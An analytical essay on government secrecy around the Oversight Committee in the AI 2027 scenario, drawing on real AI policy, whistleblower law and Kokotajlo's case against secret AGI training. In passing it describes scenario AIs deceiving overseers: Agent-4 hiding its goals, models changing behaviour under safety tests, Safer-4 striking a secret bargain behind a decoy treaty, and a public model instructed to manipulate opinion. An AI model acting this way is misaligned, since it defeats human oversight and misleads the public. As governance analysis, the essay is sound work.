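The White House in AI 2027 could hide four things about the Oversight Committee: that it exists, who sits on it and what rules govern it, what the members say and how they vote, and what the AI they control can do. A reason that justifies hiding one of these may not justify hiding another. Voters can hardly hold the committee to account if they don't know who is on it.

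### What the public finds out

At first, the secret in AI 2027 is what OpenBrain's Agent-2 can do. In January 2027, about 200 people at OpenBrain, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know its full capabilities. Britain's AI Safety Institute doesn't, although OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the institute before deploying them. OpenBrain counts only release outside the company as deployment, so it can use a model internally for months without telling the institute.

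After the October leak, the White House announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has established oversight. The public therefore knows from the start that some oversight exists. AI 2027 mentions no announcement of the committee's members, rules or votes. In September 2028, the Vice President gives voters a vague answer that doesn't mention the President or the technology executives.

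The administration also misleads people by secretly instructing the public version of Safer-4 to make them feel better about AI. This is worse than an ordinary advertising campaign, because people who want to find out about the committee will probably ask the same model.

The other deception concerns the treaty with China. In July, Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart draft a decoy treaty for the public, whose enforcement mechanism also secretly enforces their real bargain. One term of that bargain would let Safer-4 overthrow China's government in return for giving the Chinese AI a few percent more of the resources of space. The White House knows this, but as far as the story reveals, voters know only about the decoy when they elect the Vice President that November.

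### What secrecy would protect

| What the White House could hide | What the public knows in the slowdown ending | Best reason to hide it | What the reason justifies hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's existence | That the government oversees OpenBrain | None of much weight | Nothing |
| Members and rules | Vague hints | Spies could target the members | Home addresses and travel plans |
| Deliberations and votes | Nothing | China could exploit disagreements | Details, for weeks or months |
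| What the AI can do | Leaked test results and whatever the public models reveal | Thieves, terrorists and competitors could use the details | Weights, training methods and dangerous outputs |

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical details. Even after the theft of Agent-2's weights, China's last spy keeps passing on algorithmic secrets, many of them simple enough to say aloud. In July 2027, an outside tester retrains Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, and it produces alarmingly good instructions for amateurs. These risks don't justify hiding that Agent-4 can do most white-collar jobs. Disclosing that would help competitors a little by showing that the approach works, but a government can't prepare people for mass unemployment without telling them what Agent-4 can do.

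There is also a fair case for keeping the committee's discussions private for a while. If China's leaders learned that the vote was 6–4, they might guess that a little more pressure would get them a pause. Members may also be more willing to admit doubts in private. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, handles a similar problem by delaying publication. It releases its interest rate votes the same day, the minutes three weeks later, and full transcripts after about five years. The Oversight Committee would need shorter delays, because in the race ending nearly everyone is dead five years after the October vote.

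Hiding the members' names would protect them from spies, but Supreme Court justices and the President's national security advisers face similar risks, and their names are public.

### A real framework with secret rules

The real White House already has a publicly known policy on powerful AI whose rules are secret. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The White House met its August deadline. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

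高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the White House would share the details of its framework for testing AI models only with companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The threshold for which models the framework covers is classified. Five Democratic senators had written to ask for the criteria. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

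There may be good reasons to classify the test questions, since a company could train its model to pass them and a hacker could learn what the government fears most. The case for keeping the criteria from senators seems weaker. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The biggest companies therefore know rules that their smaller competitors don't. The Oversight Committee's secrecy could have the same effect, since its executive members know what the government will permit.

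The same administration can be more open when it wants to be. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories and main points of its September accord with AI companies are public.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Shortly after AI 2027 appeared, its lead author published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The essay defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the first company with AGI to wait longer, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. At Agent-4's pace, even a three-month delay would hide about 13 years of algorithmic progress.

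Kokotajlo first objects that secrecy makes mistakes more likely. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it wouldn't. An AGI project would face equally serious questions but would rely more on speculation and less on calculation. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

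His other objection applies even if the AI is aligned. The same small group would then have unprecedented power, and well-meaning members might be tempted to abuse it. For instance, they might fear being tried for earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe that competitors will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from Stalin. He still wouldn't publish the weights. Instead, he proposes that companies:

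- promise not to train AGI in secret
- publish their best internal test results once their models pass certain thresholds
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use
- publish and update a safety case, a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering the public
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission

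He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers, so 10,000 outsiders would be at the top of that range, although many would know less about the model.

One reader of the essay expected the disclosures to speed up competing American companies, which don't spy on each other as well as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. This reader thought internal test results would point those companies towards promising research and help them raise money. Another reader replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know already, while everyone else can dismiss the claims as hype until there is a credible source. There was also a worry that academics could misuse models without safeguards, which companies don't currently let them use. The suggested answer was to limit each researcher's use of the model and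 have people audit about one conversation in a thousand.

One reader doubted that openness would spread power at all. The reader argued that power belongs to whoever chooses the AI's goals, so honestly informing the President would hand it to him. If the developers tried to hold a public vote instead, the government could take over the process, or a flawed voting system could produce a bad result. The reader found it "incredibly fantastical" that humanity, in AI 2027's slowdown ending, gets any meaningful say. This is a good argument that openness isn't enough, but Kokotajlo doesn't claim that it is. He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, but he expects more people to influence the discussion first, and to notice if the group began to seize power.

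His point about China is weaker by the time the committee exists, because the committee couldn't assume that China already knew Agent-4's test results. In AI 2027, wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in August 2027, and DeepCent has to develop its own models from then on. Publishing the results in October would give China new information, but it might still be worth it, since test results don't contain the methods.

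### How whistleblowers create and restrain the committee

The committee exists because someone broke the rules and leaked the safety team's memo. The leak is somewhat lucky. In May 2027, when security clearances become compulsory, OpenBrain sidelines or fires AI safety sympathisers as potential whistleblowers. A more thorough purge could have left nobody willing to leak the memo.

In his essay, Kokotajlo predicts that companies will brief the President early, partly to protect themselves from leaks. A President who already knows the secret will think "Traitor!" when an employee speaks up. OpenBrain does brief the President in the story, but the White House still turns on the company after the leak. This may be because the whistleblower went to a newspaper, which caused a public backlash the White House couldn't ignore, instead of making a private complaint it could have suppressed.

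By March 2028, the threat of another leak helps persuade the committee to give both parties the same campaign help. The threat works only if an insider can prove what happened and someone outside can act on it. AI makes both less likely, because a project with fewer human staff has fewer possible whistleblowers, and Congress can do little against a committee that commands all the AIs.

Real employees have limited legal protection. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because of a court order. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks he feared weren't illegal. Retaliation is also hard to prove.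 OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover some of these cases. Employees could report a dangerous flaw in an AI system to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). Its sponsor, the Republican Chuck Grassley, argues that nondisclosure and severance agreements discourage people from going to the government, and 22 groups support the bill (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). But the bill was still in committee in June 2026, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging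 Congress to improve the proposals.

Since January 2026, California law has protected employees of frontier AI companies who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible and weakening other safeguards.

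These laws would give little protection to the whistleblower whose leak leads to the Oversight Committee. OpenBrain's alignment researchers would probably qualify under California's law, but only if they went to officials instead of a newspaper. By October 2027 they all have security clearances, so leaking classified parts of the memo could be a crime. A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report dangers to public safety to Congress or certain officials. It may not apply to OpenBrain, which works under an other transaction agreement (OTA) instead of an ordinary procurement contract.

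### Whether open-meeting law would apply

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 might be a way to open the committee to the public. It applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice, unless all the members are federal employees. The group needs a public charter and a membership that fairly balances different points of view. It must keep minutes, announce its meetings in advance and let the public attend. Officials can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but the charter and balance requirements still apply.

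A committee of AI company executives and officials who work for the President would struggle to meet the balance requirement. But the Act covers only groups that give advice. In October 2027, the committee decides whether a company may use its own model, so the White House could argue that the Act doesn't apply. Federal regulations also exempt groups that mainly make or carry out government decisions, if a statute or presidential directive gives them that role. A contract amendment doesn't qualify, although the President could easily issue a directive. The Act would fit better in February 2028, when the President asks the committee for advice on China.

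The President could also avoid the Act by taking away the executives' votes. In 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders at a group's meetings don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. Without the executives' votes, the committee would legally consist only of officials, and the Act wouldn't apply. The change would also solve the constitutional problem of private executives voting on public matters, so the committee might be most secret in its most lawful form.

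### What Congress could learn in private

Congress already has a way to oversee work that it can't discuss in public. The House and Senate set up intelligence committees in the 1970s after investigations revealed abuses by the CIA and FBI. The President must keep these committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. They have staff with security clearances, hold closed hearings and can subpoena witnesses.

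A congressional intelligence committee could question OpenBrain's safety team without the CEO present and find out how the Oversight Committee voted. Because both parties have seats, the opposition would learn about Agent-4 from a briefing instead of a newspaper. But the duty to inform the intelligence committees doesn't clearly cover a company's AI research, and OpenBrain's contract is with the Defense Department, which the armed services committees oversee. Congress would have to assign the job to someone. The intelligence committees do take an interest in AI companies. In December 2026, House Intelligence had a briefing scheduled on Nvidia after allegations that chips had been diverted to China, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

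Legislators would also need people who understood the evidence. Hashim and colleagues describe a bill, the draft SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The evaluators' findings would be useful to a closed committee, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A serious weakness of closed oversight is that legislators who discover something alarming can't tell anyone. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned in a briefing about a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he couldn't evaluate it without consulting staff or lawyers, and kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The public found out more than two years later, from the New York Times. A legislator who learned about Agent-4 could press the President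 for a slowdown, but a slowdown might still require a leak.

### Secrets and ignorance

If the committee published everything it knew in October 2027, nobody would learn whether Agent-4 was misaligned, because the members don't know either. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a way to tell such cases apart. He compares six real arrangements for governing AI or nuclear material and finds a different obstacle to oversight in each:

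| Kind of opacity | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough, according to Rost? | Closest match in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company hides how its criminal sentencing tool works | Yes | The committee's members, rules and votes |
| Complexity | US regulators have authorised over 1,250 medical devices that use AI | Partly | Logs too long for members to read |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn the EU's legal principles into technical rules | Partly | Engineers turn the Spec into training |
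| Epistemic | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not an AI's abilities | No | Nobody can prove that Agent-4 lacks a hidden ability |
| Adversarial | Models recognise safety tests and change their behaviour | No | Agent-4 hides its goals |
| Self-referential | AI companies write their own safety rules and judge whether they follow them | No | The committee writes the rules that limit its own power |

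Rost was the only person to rate the six cases and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but it is still a useful check on Kokotajlo's proposals. Publishing the committee's rules and votes would completely end the proprietary secrecy, and 10,000 researchers would help a lot with complexity. But no number of researchers could simply read Agent-4's goals in its weights.

Rost's answer for adversarial opacity seems too pessimistic, though. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers can catch Agent-4 because they have access to isolated copies, and the Hugging Face investigators found the falsified records only after OpenAI gave them more data. More access makes it harder for a deceptive AI to keep its lies consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch it.

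Disclosure can also help when an organization judges itself, if it reaches someone with the power to act. Until October 2027, OpenBrain mostly judges its own safety. The leaked memo doesn't reveal whether Agent-4 is misaligned, but it gives the White House and Congress a reason to step in. By the time the committee commands a superintelligence, few people outside it could act on a second leak, so any rule requiring the committee to publish would have to take effect much earlier.
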